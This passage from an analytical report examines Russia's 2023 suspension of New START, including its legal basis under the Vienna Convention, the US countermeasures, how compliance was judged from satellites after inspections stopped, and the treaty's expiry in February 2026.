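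The exchange of telemetry also ended, because the two sides had to agree each year in the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) on how many launches to share data from.

Russia promised to stay within the central limits until the treaty expired. Arms Control Today reported that Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, called this "nothing more than a gesture of goodwill". In Russia's view, then, the limits were no longer binding.

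Russia also continued to announce its missile launches under a separate agreement signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1988. Each side must give the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, including the planned date, the launch area and the expected impact area. Both governments had good reason to keep the agreement even when relations were poor, because the notices protect both countries by making it less likely that a test will be mistaken for an attack, and they reveal nothing about how many warheads either side has deployed.

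### Russia's stated reasons

The Russian foreign ministry explained the decision later on 21 February in a statement reposted as *Russia suspends START treaty*. Its main complaint was Western support for Ukraine. New START's preamble referred to mutual trust and "indivisible security", the principle that neither side should make itself safer at the other's expense. The ministry argued that Russia would not have signed without those principles, and that the United States had abandoned them by seeking Russia's defeat.

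Russia said it could reverse the suspension if Washington made "honest efforts towards general de-escalation". Until then, it said, steps to accommodate Washington on New START were "absolutely out of the question". Russia was demanding a change in American policy on Ukraine, which no concession on inspections could meet.

The two countries had carried out arms treaties before while one of them armed the other's enemies. Moscow admitted the first American inspectors to Votkinsk in July 1988, when the United States was supplying Afghan fighters at war with Soviet troops. One difference is that the Afghans, unlike Ukraine, were not attacking Moscow's nuclear bases.

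Putin also raised British and French nuclear weapons. He said that before discussing a return to the treaty, Russia had to understand what NATO countries such as France wanted and how to take account of their arsenals. The ministry argued that Russia was right to view American, British and French weapons as "a single whole". It said Britain and France had shown they were involved in the treaty's affairs when they joined all other NATO members in a statement backing the American position on New START.

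This was a weak reason for suspending a treaty between two countries. Britain and France already had nuclear weapons when Russia signed New START in 2010 and agreed to extend it in 2021, and a statement of support did not enlarge their arsenals. The point makes more sense as a demand about the next treaty. Johnson (2025) writes in *Sealing Pandora's Box*, a Georgetown law journal note, that Moscow has insisted on including Britain and France in future talks, while Washington has insisted on including China.

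The ministry also raised two older complaints. It said the United States had kept developing missile defences, even though Russia had warned when the treaty was signed that New START could work only if the United States refrained. It also repeated that Washington had improperly removed more than 100 launchers and bombers from the treaty's count. The two sides had never settled this dispute over conversions.

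### Inspecting bomber bases during a war

Russia's most serious argument was that inspections had become dangerous to the country being inspected. In December 2022 drones attacked Engels, a base for Russia's long-range bombers (Leone, 2023, *Russia officially suspends New START treaty, State spox says*). The foreign ministry said Ukraine had carried out such attacks with American technical and intelligence help, to probe the defences of sites covered by New START. It called the American demand for access to these sites "utterly cynical". In its statement, the ministry gave no evidence that the United States had helped.

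The worry is reasonable even without that evidence. An American team at Engels would have seen which bombers were damaged or under repair and how the Russians had arranged their guards and air defences. An eyewitness account of the damage would help Ukraine plan its next attack. The ban on photographs would not have done much to prevent this, because Russia could not check what inspectors told American intelligence officers when they got home, or what Washington then passed to Ukraine.

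Inspections also now carried more risk for Russia than for the United States, even though both had equal inspection rights. Nobody was attacking American bomber bases, so Russian inspectors would have learned little there that anyone could use in the war.

The U.S. State Department replied in March 2023 that inspections "do not threaten Russian security", because the treaty let each side protect the sites it opened. This did not fully answer the objection, since warhead covers, escorts and the ban on cameras protected weapon designs well but were less effective at hiding a burnt-out bomber or a new missile battery from a team driving across an airfield.

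The argument justified a much narrower step than suspending the treaty. American satellites could photograph parked bombers without any treaty, so an inspection would only have added detail. The danger was also much greater at the few air bases Russia was using in the war than at silo fields and submarine bases that played no part in the fighting.

Russia could also have used New START's exemption clause to exempt only its bomber bases from inspection. It could have argued similarly for withholding notifications about bombers, since these reported where the aircraft were, but that argument did not apply to notifications about missiles in silos.

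Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, gave a broader explanation in remarks carried by TASS, saying that what the Americans wanted on inspections was "unrealizable amid the current confrontation". That comes closer to describing what Russia did, but it is a political judgment about relations with Washington and has little to do with the safety of particular bases.

### Was the suspension legal?

Article XIV of New START let either side withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had "jeopardized its supreme interests". Withdrawal would take effect three months after notice, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The New START Agreement* (2024). The treaty had no clause on suspension.

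Russia therefore had to rely on the general law of treaties, set out mainly in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Russia is a party to the convention, while the United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it, as Chatham House's *Nuclear stability for all put at risk by Putin's speech* (2023) points out. Lawyers widely regard the convention's main rules on breach and changed circumstances as customary law, which binds both countries even without ratification.

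Article 57 of the convention allows a suspension if the treaty provides for it or all the parties agree to it. Neither condition was met. The ministry instead made two claims that match other articles of the convention.

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party to a two-country treaty violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, the other may suspend it. Russia's foreign ministry declared the United States "in material breach". Its case would have been strong if its count of 901 American launchers and bombers had been correct, because the limit of 800 was one of the treaty's central provisions. But the count depended on Russia's weak claim that conversions had to be irreversible.

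Russia had also known about the conversions for years when it agreed to the extension in 2021. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state loses the right to invoke a breach if, knowing the facts, it has accepted through its conduct that the treaty stays in operation. Russia could answer that it had protested throughout.

Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said the situation was "radically different" from the one in which the two sides had drafted and signed the treaty, according to *Russia Handed Note to US on Suspension of Moscow's Participation* (2023), a report by the state outlet Sputnik. This argument is hard to win under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances. The circumstances that changed must have been an essential basis for agreeing to the treaty, and the change must radically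 transform what the parties still have to do under it.

Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, and Marshall Brown, who also worked on the treaty, argued that American aid to Ukraine did neither. *Has New START Reached a Dead End?* (Parsie, 2024) summarises their case. Gottemoeller and Brown were defending their own treaty, but their reading fits the text. In 2023 Russia owed the same reports and the same 18 inspections a year as in 2011, under the same limits. The exemption clause already covered Russia's strongest possible objection, that admitting inspectors to a base under attack is a heavier duty than admitting them in peacetime.

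Article 62 also bars a state from relying on a change that results from its own breach of an international obligation to the other party, which is even harder for Russia to overcome. Russia's invasion of Ukraine broke the United Nations Charter's ban on the use of force, an obligation Russia owes to every other member, including the United States. The American policy Russia complained of was largely a response to that invasion.

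Russia also stopped sending notifications on the day it gave notice of the suspension. Except in cases of special urgency, Article 65 requires a state to give three months' notice before suspending a treaty, so that the other party can object.

The United States told Russia in a diplomatic note on 14 March that the suspension was "legally invalid" and that Russia was still bound by the treaty. In the reasons it published the next day, it denied that the conversions breached the treaty and said that its support for Ukraine did not excuse Russia from its obligations. The American legal position was much stronger than Russia's.

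The dispute made little practical difference, because no court had authority to decide it. In 2007, Russia had similarly suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and other non-nuclear weapons. That treaty's withdrawal clause had the same "supreme interests" wording (Opinio Juris, *Russia "Suspends" Participation in Conventional Forces Treaty*, 2007). The United States never recognised the suspension, and Russia never resumed its participation, according to the Russian news site Republic.ru (2023).

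In *Treaties in Limbo*, a student post for the Fordham International Law Journal, Caroline Zisette points out that the Vienna Convention sets no limit on how long a suspension may last and does not make clear whether a state may suspend the provisions that make a treaty work while the treaty stays in force. Clearer rules might help future negotiators, but they would probably not have changed much in 2023, since Russia's legal case for suspension already failed under the existing rules.

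### Why Russia did not withdraw

Suspending the treaty meant Russia could offer to return to it in exchange for something else. Parsie argues that Moscow wanted leverage over American policy on Ukraine, as does the Polish research institute PISM in *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty*. The Los Angeles Times' *Did Putin just inch Russia and the U.S. closer to nuclear war?* (2023) adds that the suspension might give legal cover to Russia's earlier refusals to admit inspectors, and would please Russian hardliners.

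The Russian military analyst Pavel Luzin was more dismissive. In *Nuclear bluffing* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2023), he called it "a common Russian trick" to suspend a treaty and then contrast this with American withdrawals. The United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. Luzin thought New START was of no real interest to Russia, whose arsenal was shrinking anyway because old weapons were being retired faster than new ones arrived.

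If Luzin was right about the arsenal, though, Russia had a reason to want the limits kept. They barely constrained Russia, and they stopped the United States from loading its large stock of spare warheads onto missiles with room for them. Withdrawal would have ended the American limits within three months. Suspension let Russia drop the checks while the United States, which insisted that the treaty was still in force, remained bound by the limits.

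### The American countermeasures

Because Washington called the suspension invalid, it was still obliged to give Russia data, notifications and access to American bases, and it needed a legal reason to withhold them. It could have withdrawn under Article XIV, which lets a party leave if extraordinary events jeopardise its supreme interests, but Gottemoeller and Brown did not think the suspension met that test. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), an American think tank critical of the treaty, found this "curious", since in 2010 the Obama administration had called the loss of inspections dangerous and urged the Senate to restore them quickly. The criticism is fair, although withdrawing would also have freed Russia from the treaty's limits.

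The Biden administration chose countermeasures. Under international law, a state injured by another's breach may stop performing some of its own obligations to induce the other to comply again. Its response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. A senior official said countermeasures let the United States act "without actually suspending the treaty ourselves". Johnson considers the American measures "arguably legal".

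The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes two rounds of countermeasures. Before the data exchange due on 30 March, the United States confirmed that Russia would not send its declaration, and then withheld its own. In May it published its three totals under the treaty's central limits, including 1,419 deployed warheads, but not the full declaration, which covered individual bases. It kept sending notifications for three months after Russia had stopped.

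On 1 June the United States took three more steps:

1. It stopped sending notifications about the status and location of its missiles and launchers.
2. It revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew, refused pending applications and cancelled the standing clearances for Russian inspection planes.
3. It announced that it would provide no telemetry from its missile launches.

The table compares what each government had stopped by then.

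| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections on its territory | Blocked from August 2022 | Blocked from June 2023 |
| Data exchange | Stopped in February 2023 | Stopped in March 2023 |
| Notifications | Stopped in February 2023 | Stopped in June 2023 |
| BCC meetings | Refused | Still offered |
| Central limits | Promised to observe them | Observed them |
| Launch notices under the 1988 agreement | Continued | Continued |

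The United States also continued to give notice of major nuclear exercises under a separate agreement from 1989.

### Whether the countermeasures could bring Russia back

American officials said the countermeasures were meant to encourage Russia to comply again. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said on 2 June that they would also ensure that Russia did not benefit from a treaty it refused to carry out. The countermeasures achieved this second aim but put little pressure on Russia to comply.

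Revoking the visas had almost no practical effect on Russia, which had last announced an inspection of an American base on 25 February 2020. The telemetry decision also did not deprive Russia of any data it was about to receive, because the two sides had not agreed on any launches for which to share telemetry.

The data and notifications were worth more, but Moscow could have expected to lose them when it stopped sending its own. Two days after Putin's speech, the Los Angeles Times article had said that Washington might match the suspension. If Russia was prepared to accept that loss in February, it was unlikely to change its mind because of it in June. Russia wanted a change in American policy on Ukraine in return for resuming participation, and the countermeasures did not offer one.

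The American measures helped complete the breakdown in the exchange of information. Until June 2023, the United States still sent notifications that kept Russia up to date on American forces. After that, neither government received such updates from the other. Zisette writes that the American measures compounded the loss of transparency, which is true of what Russia could learn about the United States. They did not reduce what the United States knew about Russia, because Moscow alone had decided to withhold that information.

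The Biden administration could have kept sending notifications in the hope of making a return to the treaty easier. This would have preserved Russia's record of American forces and perhaps reduced the chance of a miscalculation. But the United States would have had to reveal its missile movements indefinitely to a government that revealed none of its own, and Russia had shown no interest in reciprocating during the three months when Washington tried this. On balance, the first round of countermeasures seems easier to defend than the cancellation of visas, which gained the United States nothing while Russia was sending no inspectors and weakened the American claim that Russian teams were free to come.

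The State Department said it would reverse all of its measures if Russia complied again, and Sullivan offered arms control talks without preconditions. Russia turned down the talks in December 2023, citing the "acute conflict around Ukraine". Steven Pifer, Victor Mizin and Patricia Jaworek wrote that month in the Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* that they saw no sign Russia would return, and that the suspension would most likely last until the treaty expired.

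## Judging compliance without inspectors, 2023 to 2026

The last declarations the two governments exchanged described their forces on 1 September 2022. According to *United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*, Russia had 1,549 deployed warheads on 540 missiles and bombers, and 759 launchers and bombers in all. The United States declared 1,420 deployed warheads. Once Russia stopped its declarations and notifications in February 2023, American analysts had to judge its compliance from satellites, other intelligence and their old records. They could tell that Russia had not gone far over the warhead limit, but not whether it had gone slightly over.

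The years from 2023 to 2026 are a natural experiment in what national technical means (NTM) can establish alone, but a rough one, because analysts started with twelve years of treaty data and nobody has since counted the Russian warheads to check their conclusions.

### The State Department's findings

The Senate required a report on the treaty by 31 January each year. The table compares the reports on four years, all without inspections.

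| Year | What Russia provided under the treaty | Finding on the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Declarations and notifications | Russia complied with the treaty |
| 2022 | Declarations and notifications | Probably under the limit at the end of the year, but no finding for the whole year |
| 2023 | Notifications until 28 February | No large-scale activity above the limits |
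| 2024 | Nothing | "High confidence" of no large-scale activity above the limits, but possibly a small excess for parts of the year |

The department certified Russia's compliance for 2021 even though no inspector had visited a Russian base that year. In *Trust Without Verification* (2022), Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon arms control official, objected to certifying compliance without inspections. A year later the department declined to certify Russia's compliance. By then Russia was refusing inspections that the United States had requested, and its declared total had risen from 1,456 warheads in March 2021 to 1,549, one below the treaty limit. The earlier margin of 94 warheads was large enough that a modest error in the Russian figure would not have mattered, but now any error could have meant that Russia was over the limit. The department added that any excess earlier in 2022 was not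 militarily significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

In July 2023 the State Department said Russia had still not engaged in significant activity above the limits, but that American confidence "will diminish over time", as quoted in Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024). The department promised to tell the Senate immediately if it saw signs that Russia meant to break out of the limits, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*.

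Eighteen months later, in the *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* covering 2024, the department still had high confidence that there had been no large-scale excess. But it wrote that Russia had probably stayed near the limit for most of 2024 and "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" at times. It called this a "serious compliance concern".

The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2024) defines a "violation" as conduct that the United States has determined to be contrary to a treaty obligation. A "compliance concern" means there is reason to suspect a breach, but the facts or the law remain uncertain. The department found that Russia had violated its duties on inspections, declarations, notifications and meetings, but it had only a concern about the number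 of warheads. Russia repeated in December 2024 that it would keep to the limits, but it declined to discuss the American doubts or provide information that might settle them.

The State Department does not appear to have published a report on 2025. One was due on 31 January 2026, five days before the treaty expired, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) still cited the report on 2024 in a source list it issued in late February. The last public American finding therefore leaves out the treaty's final thirteen months. According to NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't*, the duty to report ended with the treaty, as did the duty to certify each year that American NTM were good enough to monitor Russian compliance.

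### Why a large excess would probably have shown

In December 2023 the Deep Cuts Commission judged that each side could still count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence, but would grow less confident about warheads. Satellites cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, but they have a much better chance of detecting the work needed to change that number on hundreds of missiles.

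Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that Russia would need months to load its submarines fully and perhaps several years to change the warhead loads on all its land-based missiles. Crews would have to open silo after silo and bring warheads out of storage, and each submarine would have to come into port. Russia could arm its bombers within hours or days, but the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead whatever it carried, so this would not have put Russia over the limit.

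Even private analysts, such as Kristensen and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists, can follow such work using commercial satellite images. In December 2025 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, announced that crews had loaded the last new Yars missile into its silo in the Kaluga region, home of the Kozelsk missile field. But images from March 2026 showed two silos there where construction had not started. American intelligence agencies presumably take better images, and more often.

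Mobile missiles are harder to watch. Russia has given at least five mobile-missile divisions a laser called Peresvet to cover their movements, and Kristensen and colleagues think it may be partly intended to blind satellites. New START's ban on interfering with satellites lapsed with the treaty in February 2026.

### What the missing reports had supplied

The State Department's report on 2024 explains why the Americans could not be more precise. Russia's declarations had divided its warhead total between land-based and submarine missiles and given a figure for each base. Its notifications had shown when missiles and their warheads entered or left the total, and inspectors had checked the declared warhead loads during Type One inspections.

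Satellites can partly replace the notifications, because a submarine in a shipyard is hard to hide, but they cannot replace the declarations of how many warheads each missile carried or the inspectors' counts that checked them. A 2023 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, illustrated the problem with a scale drawing that showed how small a single nuclear weapon is beside Russian missiles and other delivery vehicles.

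The department wrote that without the declarations, the United States lacked a baseline for judging the number of deployed warheads and had lost a principal means of learning which weapons Russia had scrapped or converted. The report lists the missiles that the United States eliminated in 2024, including three Minuteman IIIs used in test launches, but gives no figures for Russia.

### A submarine leaves the shipyard

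Russia has 13 missile submarines with 16 missiles each. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), the table that accompanies the estimate by Kristensen and colleagues, assumes four warheads on each missile, or 64 per submarine. Suppose that Russia is at its last declared total and that one submarine is finishing an overhaul with its tubes empty:

1. Russia has 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit.
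2. The overhaul ends and the crew loads 16 missiles carrying 64 warheads. The total rises to 1,613, which is 63 over the limit.
3. Three weeks later, another submarine goes in for overhaul and its crew unloads 64 warheads. The total falls back to 1,549.

Russia would have exceeded the limit for three weeks without putting an extra warhead on any missile. It could have avoided this by unloading the second submarine before loading the first, and it may always do it in that order.

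While Russia was still sending notifications, the Americans would have learned within days when crews loaded or unloaded the missiles. They could have used the declared figures for the submarine bases to estimate roughly how many warheads to add or subtract. With satellites alone, they might see both submarines at the yard but miss the days on which crews moved the missiles, and they would have to guess how many warheads each missile carried. The Bulava missile, which eight of the submarines carry, can hold six warheads instead of four, so a submarine with fully loaded missiles would add 96 warheads to the count instead of 64.

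An excess of this kind would fit the department's wording about "portions of 2024". The department's examples of useful notifications include one about a submarine entering long-term maintenance. But it kept further details of its findings in a classified annex, so it may have meant something else. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says the assessment came from national technical means (NTM).

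Russia's declared warhead totals often moved by this much. The total rose by 75 in the six months before the last declaration. Between September 2019 and March 2020 it fell by 100, while deployed missiles and bombers fell from 513 to 485, according to Russia Matters' *Latest New START Numbers Show US, Russia Remain in Compliance* (2020). The drop averaged between three and four warheads for each of the 28 missiles and bombers lost, so the retirement of old single-warhead missiles cannot have been the whole cause. Outsiders had to guess at the other causes because they lacked the notifications that the US government had.

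In 2025, a new submarine, the *Knyaz Pozharskiy*, joined Russia's Pacific Fleet. If its missiles carry the estimated load, it added 64 warheads to the force. A Ukrainian drone attack that June destroyed seven Tu-95 bombers, which would have taken at most seven warheads off the treaty total. Russia may have offset the rest of the increase by unloading an older submarine or some land-based missiles. The American government has not said publicly whether Russia did so.

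Inspections would have reduced these doubts, but the department conceded that inspections, declarations and notifications together "would not have eliminated all uncertainty" about the number of Russian warheads in 2024. Inspectors could check at most ten missiles a year out of several hundred, each on a single day. The department still called the measures "uniquely valuable", because they would have given it Russian figures to test. A government also takes some risk when it declares a false figure, and Russia avoided that risk by declaring nothing.

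### How far independent estimates can help

Kristensen and colleagues estimate that in March 2026, a month after the treaty expired, Russia had about 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarine missiles. The total of 1,596 exceeds the old limit even without bombers, yet they write that Russia "appears to remain below the limits". They say their figures differ from New START's because the treaty counted bombers differently. That explains much of the gap between their estimate of 1,796 deployed warheads and the treaty figures, but not why the missile warheads alone exceed the limit.

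More likely, the estimate is too coarse to settle the question. The authors warn that all their warhead numbers carry significant uncertainty, but they give no margin of error for the deployed total. To give some idea of how large it might be, the table starts from their figures, adds one warhead for each of about 54 operational bombers, as the treaty would have required, and then changes one or two of their assumptions at a time.

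| Assumption | Deployed warheads under treaty rules |
|---|---|
| Estimate as published, plus 54 bombers | 1,650 |
| One more submarine in overhaul | 1,586 |
| Four warheads on each SS-18 missile instead of five | 1,610 |
| Both of these changes | 1,546 |
| Six warheads on each deployed Bulava missile instead of four | 1,874 |

Two small, plausible changes bring Russia under the limit. According to the paper, one or two submarines of each class are usually out of service, and it assumes one.

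The estimate also can't serve as independent evidence that Russia complied, because it partly assumes compliance. An SS-18 can carry ten warheads, but *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* counts five because Russia would have had to reduce the load to meet the treaty limit. It counts four on each Bulava for the same reason. If Russia had secretly kept fuller loads, this method would not reveal it.

Changes in the estimate are also hard to interpret. *Russian nuclear weapons 2023* (2023) gives a figure of 1,674 deployed strategic warheads, which is 122 lower than the 2026 figure. Some of the rise may be real, since Russia has added submarines and Yars missiles. But the 2026 total also reflects a new assumption that a third regiment of SS-18s at the Dombarovsky base is active. A regiment has at least six missiles, so this assumption alone adds 30 warheads or more.

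In March 2026 US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, published an estimate of about 2,600 warheads for Russia's long-range forces. Kristensen and colleagues, whose own estimate is 2,606, say this was the first time in more than three decades that the US government had disclosed how many warheads it thought Russia had. The close match supports both estimates of the stockpile's size, but it is little evidence of compliance, because both numbers include stored warheads that New START never limited. They also warn that governments and private analysts often repeat each other's estimates, which can make a number look better confirmed than it is.

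Riddle's *Russian strategic forces after the START treaty* argues that Russia was inflating its figures and may have had fewer usable weapons than it declared. Russia reported 540 deployed missiles and bombers in its last declaration, though the number had never exceeded 528 in more than ten years under the treaty. A government might inflate its figures to look stronger just before it stopped reporting them. The rise could also be genuine, since new submarines were entering service. Visits by American inspectors to the submarine bases would have helped to show which explanation was right, because they could have seen which boats had missiles aboard.

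### What inspectors learned besides compliance

Russian officials thought the United States was getting more from the treaty than proof of compliance. In April 2023, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that ending inspections and data sharing would hinder American intelligence, which had used "any channel, any window to see into our military world", according to Hiroshima for Global Peace. Ryabkov was defending the suspension and had reason to exaggerate. But at the bases they visited, inspectors did learn how many warheads each deployed missile carried, which satellites could not have shown.

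Those figures also showed how much room Russia had left on its missiles, and so how many warheads it could add in a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Both estimates depend on knowing the present loads. If the SS-18s already carried ten warheads each, for example, 200 of the 400 would already be in place.

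Inspections also let analysts check their own methods. An analyst who had estimated from other intelligence that a missile carried three warheads could compare that figure with the declared load, and sometimes with an inspector's count. US analysts have had no new counts to correct such estimates since 2020, and no new declarations since 2023.

Some former American officials thought the loss of inspections mattered less. The National Institute for Public Policy called the State Department's reassurance about Russian numbers in 2022 "wishful thinking", and quoted Paula DeSutter's view that New START's verifiability was "very, very low" even as designed. Her view would mean that the inspections had never provided much assurance, which seems too harsh. Ten counts a year could not prove an exact total, but together with the declarations they gave the Americans a Russian figure for each base and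 a fair chance of exposing a large lie.

### Does a small excess matter?

An excess of the size the State Department had in mind has little military significance. The 63 extra warheads in the submarine example are 4 per cent of the limit. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia also has about 810 long-range warheads in storage, which the treaty did not limit. The department concluded that Russia's violations in 2024 did not threaten American national security and that no dangerous imbalance existed. NTM had therefore been adequate by the American standard of effective verification, which requires only timely warning of militarily significant cheating.

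NTI made the opposing argument, warning that losing the exchange of information "opens the door for worst-case scenario planning". Unable to check, each side would prepare for the largest force the other might have, and the other would respond to those preparations.

Russia's short-range nuclear weapons offer some evidence for this, because no treaty has ever required Russia to declare them or let inspectors count them. For several years the US government could say only that Russia had between 1,000 and 2,000. In 2020 the head of US Strategic Command predicted that Russia's whole stockpile would probably grow significantly over the next decade, mainly because of these weapons. By March 2026 the growth had not happened, and the State Department reported no sign of a large-scale increase. Kristensen and colleagues write that the American military tends to favour high estimates in its threat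 assessments. The highest estimate for the short-range weapons was twice the lowest, while the public doubt in early 2025 about the long-range weapons that New START covered was over a "small number" above 1,550.

The evidence that doubts about the 1,550 limit have changed American plans is weaker. In 2023 members of the House Armed Services Committee called the treaty's extension "naive" and said that Russia could not be trusted, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, a White House arms control official, said the United States might need to deploy more warheads in the coming years. Congress then provided $62 million in July 2025 towards reopening the converted submarine tubes. But Vaddi's stated reason was the growth of adversaries' arsenals, and American officials increasingly worried about China, whose forces New START never covered. Those pressures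 would have existed even if inspections in Russia had continued.

Doubt about Russian numbers made it easier to argue against keeping the limits. In January 2026 Mast (2026), the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to the secretary of state that Russia had "repeatedly and blatantly violated the treaty". Russia had violated the provisions on inspections and data, but the State Department had never found that it exceeded the limits. A few on-site counts at Russian bases could not have excused those violations, but they would have given supporters of the limits firmer evidence than Russia's promises.

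Russian planners have a similar problem. The United States published its total for March 2023 but not for that September. It could add hundreds of warheads to its submarines within months. Moscow can learn a good deal about American plans from budgets and congressional hearings, but not how many warheads a particular Trident missile carries.

American doubts are likely to grow as Russia replaces its missiles. At Tatishchevo, in south-western Russia, 60 silos have held Topol-M missiles with one warhead each. Russia has begun replacing them with the Yars, which can carry three. Satellite images from February 2026 showed construction at the first five silos, and Kristensen and colleagues expect the work to take several more years. Analysts will probably be able to follow it silo by silo, but they will not be able to tell from images whether the finished field holds 60 warheads or 180.

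## The treaty's expiry in February 2026 and what followed

New START expired on 5 February 2026 because its terms allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two governments had used in 2021. They needed a new treaty to keep binding limits. They had not negotiated one since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026).

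There was no quicker way than a treaty to make a binding agreement. When the US Senate approved New START in 2010, it declared that presidents could make further arms reduction agreements only as treaties, which need a two-thirds Senate vote. A president could still make a non-binding promise to keep to the old limits for a while, and in September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to exchange such promises.

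### Putin's one-year offer

On 22 September Putin said Russia was prepared to keep to the three central limits for one year after the treaty expired, if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections, data exchanges or notifications, so each side would have had to keep judging the other's forces with national technical means (NTM), as it had since 2023.

Putin also set the vague condition that Washington refrain from steps that would "undermine or disrupt the existing balance of deterrence". Some Russian officials had suggested that new American missile defences might affect Russia's willingness to keep to the limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Moscow could therefore have dropped the arrangement over Golden Dome, the missile shield Donald Trump wants to build, even if the United States had deployed no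 extra warheads.

Trump told a reporter that the offer "sounds like a good idea to me", but his government never formally answered it. In January 2026 he said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires." He also told The New York Times that he "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese", though he thought China should be included (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). But on 4 February his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said it was "impossible to do something that doesn't include China" (quoted in Kimball, 2026, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*).

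### Should Washington have accepted?

American experts disagreed mainly about China. Opponents of the offer wanted the United States to be free to load more warheads onto its missiles, because it might have to deter Russia and China at the same time. Some also feared that a one-year promise would create an expectation of yearly renewals.

Supporters answered that the United States could keep preparing to load warheads during the year, and that it would gain time to decide what to do about China without worrying about new Russian deployments. On 3 February Rose Gottemoeller warned senators that if the United States ignored the offer and began deploying more warheads, Russia could quickly pull ahead.

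The supporters had the better argument for a one-year commitment. Some of the offer's opponents said that loading extra warheads might take several years, so a promise lasting until February 2027 would have delayed little that the United States was ready to do. The worry about renewals is harder to dismiss, because most of the reasons for accepting a first year would also have applied to a second.

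Some experts also objected to the lack of checks, which they said left them unsure whether Putin had made the offer in good faith. Others proposed restarting inspections and data exchanges before the treaty expired, to set a baseline for the year of informal limits. Russia would have declared its warheads again, base by base and missile by missile, and American inspectors would have checked some of the figures. Analysts could then have used satellites to look for changes from a record that was a few months old, instead of one from September 2022.

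In 2011 American inspectors made 16 visits in about eight and a half months. At that pace they could have made about eight between Putin's offer and the treaty's expiry, or three or four if they had started after a 10 December Senate hearing on the offer. So few visits could not have confirmed Russia's total, but they would have made a false declaration riskier. The new declaration would probably have been more useful than the visits.

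Moscow would have had to grant access it had refused since 2022, and it had made any return to the treaty's checks conditional on a change in American policy on Ukraine. The United States would also have had to issue visas and resume its own reports. The idea was still worth trying, because the two sides had already agreed on procedures and a Russian refusal would have done Washington very little harm. Neither government appears to have taken it up.

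### The reported handshake

As the treaty expired, American and Russian representatives were holding talks in Abu Dhabi. On 5 February the news site Axios reported that they had discussed an informal understanding to observe the treaty's limits for six months while arms control negotiations resumed. Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. The Federation of American Scientists noted that neither president had agreed to the understanding and that Axios did not say whether it included any verification. According to *New START Expiry* (2026), a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, an American official reportedly said that continued observance would have to rest on a "handshake".

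The same day, Trump wrote on social media that American nuclear experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" rather than extend New START, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*.

Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, explained the American position on 6 February in a speech to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. He said a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026 and going forward", as Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters. DiNanno wanted a new agreement to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the short-range ones that New START left out, and to address China's growing stockpile. He also said the United States had weapons in storage that it could deploy if the president ordered it. The Washington Times (2026) interpreted the speech as a refusal to keep observing the expired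 treaty.

China and Russia each responded with a condition that the other parties were unlikely to meet. China's ambassador said his country would not join nuclear disarmament talks "at this stage" and that the two largest nuclear powers should cut their arsenals first. The Russian ambassador, Gennady Gatilov, said Russia would take part only if Britain and France did too, according to Naharnet's *US urges new three-way nuclear deal with Russia and China* (2026).

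On 11 February Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told parliament that Russia would keep to the central limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. He said Moscow had reason to believe Washington was in no hurry to go above them. Later that month a reporter asked Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, whether there was a "gentlemen's agreement" on the limits. "I know of no such agreement," Yeaw said, adding that the matter was "still in the President's hands" (DeCamp, *State Department Official*).

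Most likely, the negotiators discussed an understanding and Trump never adopted it. Even if he had, it might have had little effect. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, American arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) argued that without agreed definitions or verification, each side could do more or less as it liked.

Lavrov's condition has this problem. By Russia's count, which includes the converted submarine tubes and bombers, the United States had been 101 launchers and bombers over the limit of 800 since 2018. Moscow evidently overlooks this for now, but it could return to that count whenever it wanted a reason to drop its restraint. Reversing the conversions could also put the United States over the limit by the American count. The United States declared exactly 800 in March 2019. If the total is still close to that, reopening the 56 closed tubes and restoring 30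 B-52s would bring it to about 886.

### What ended in law

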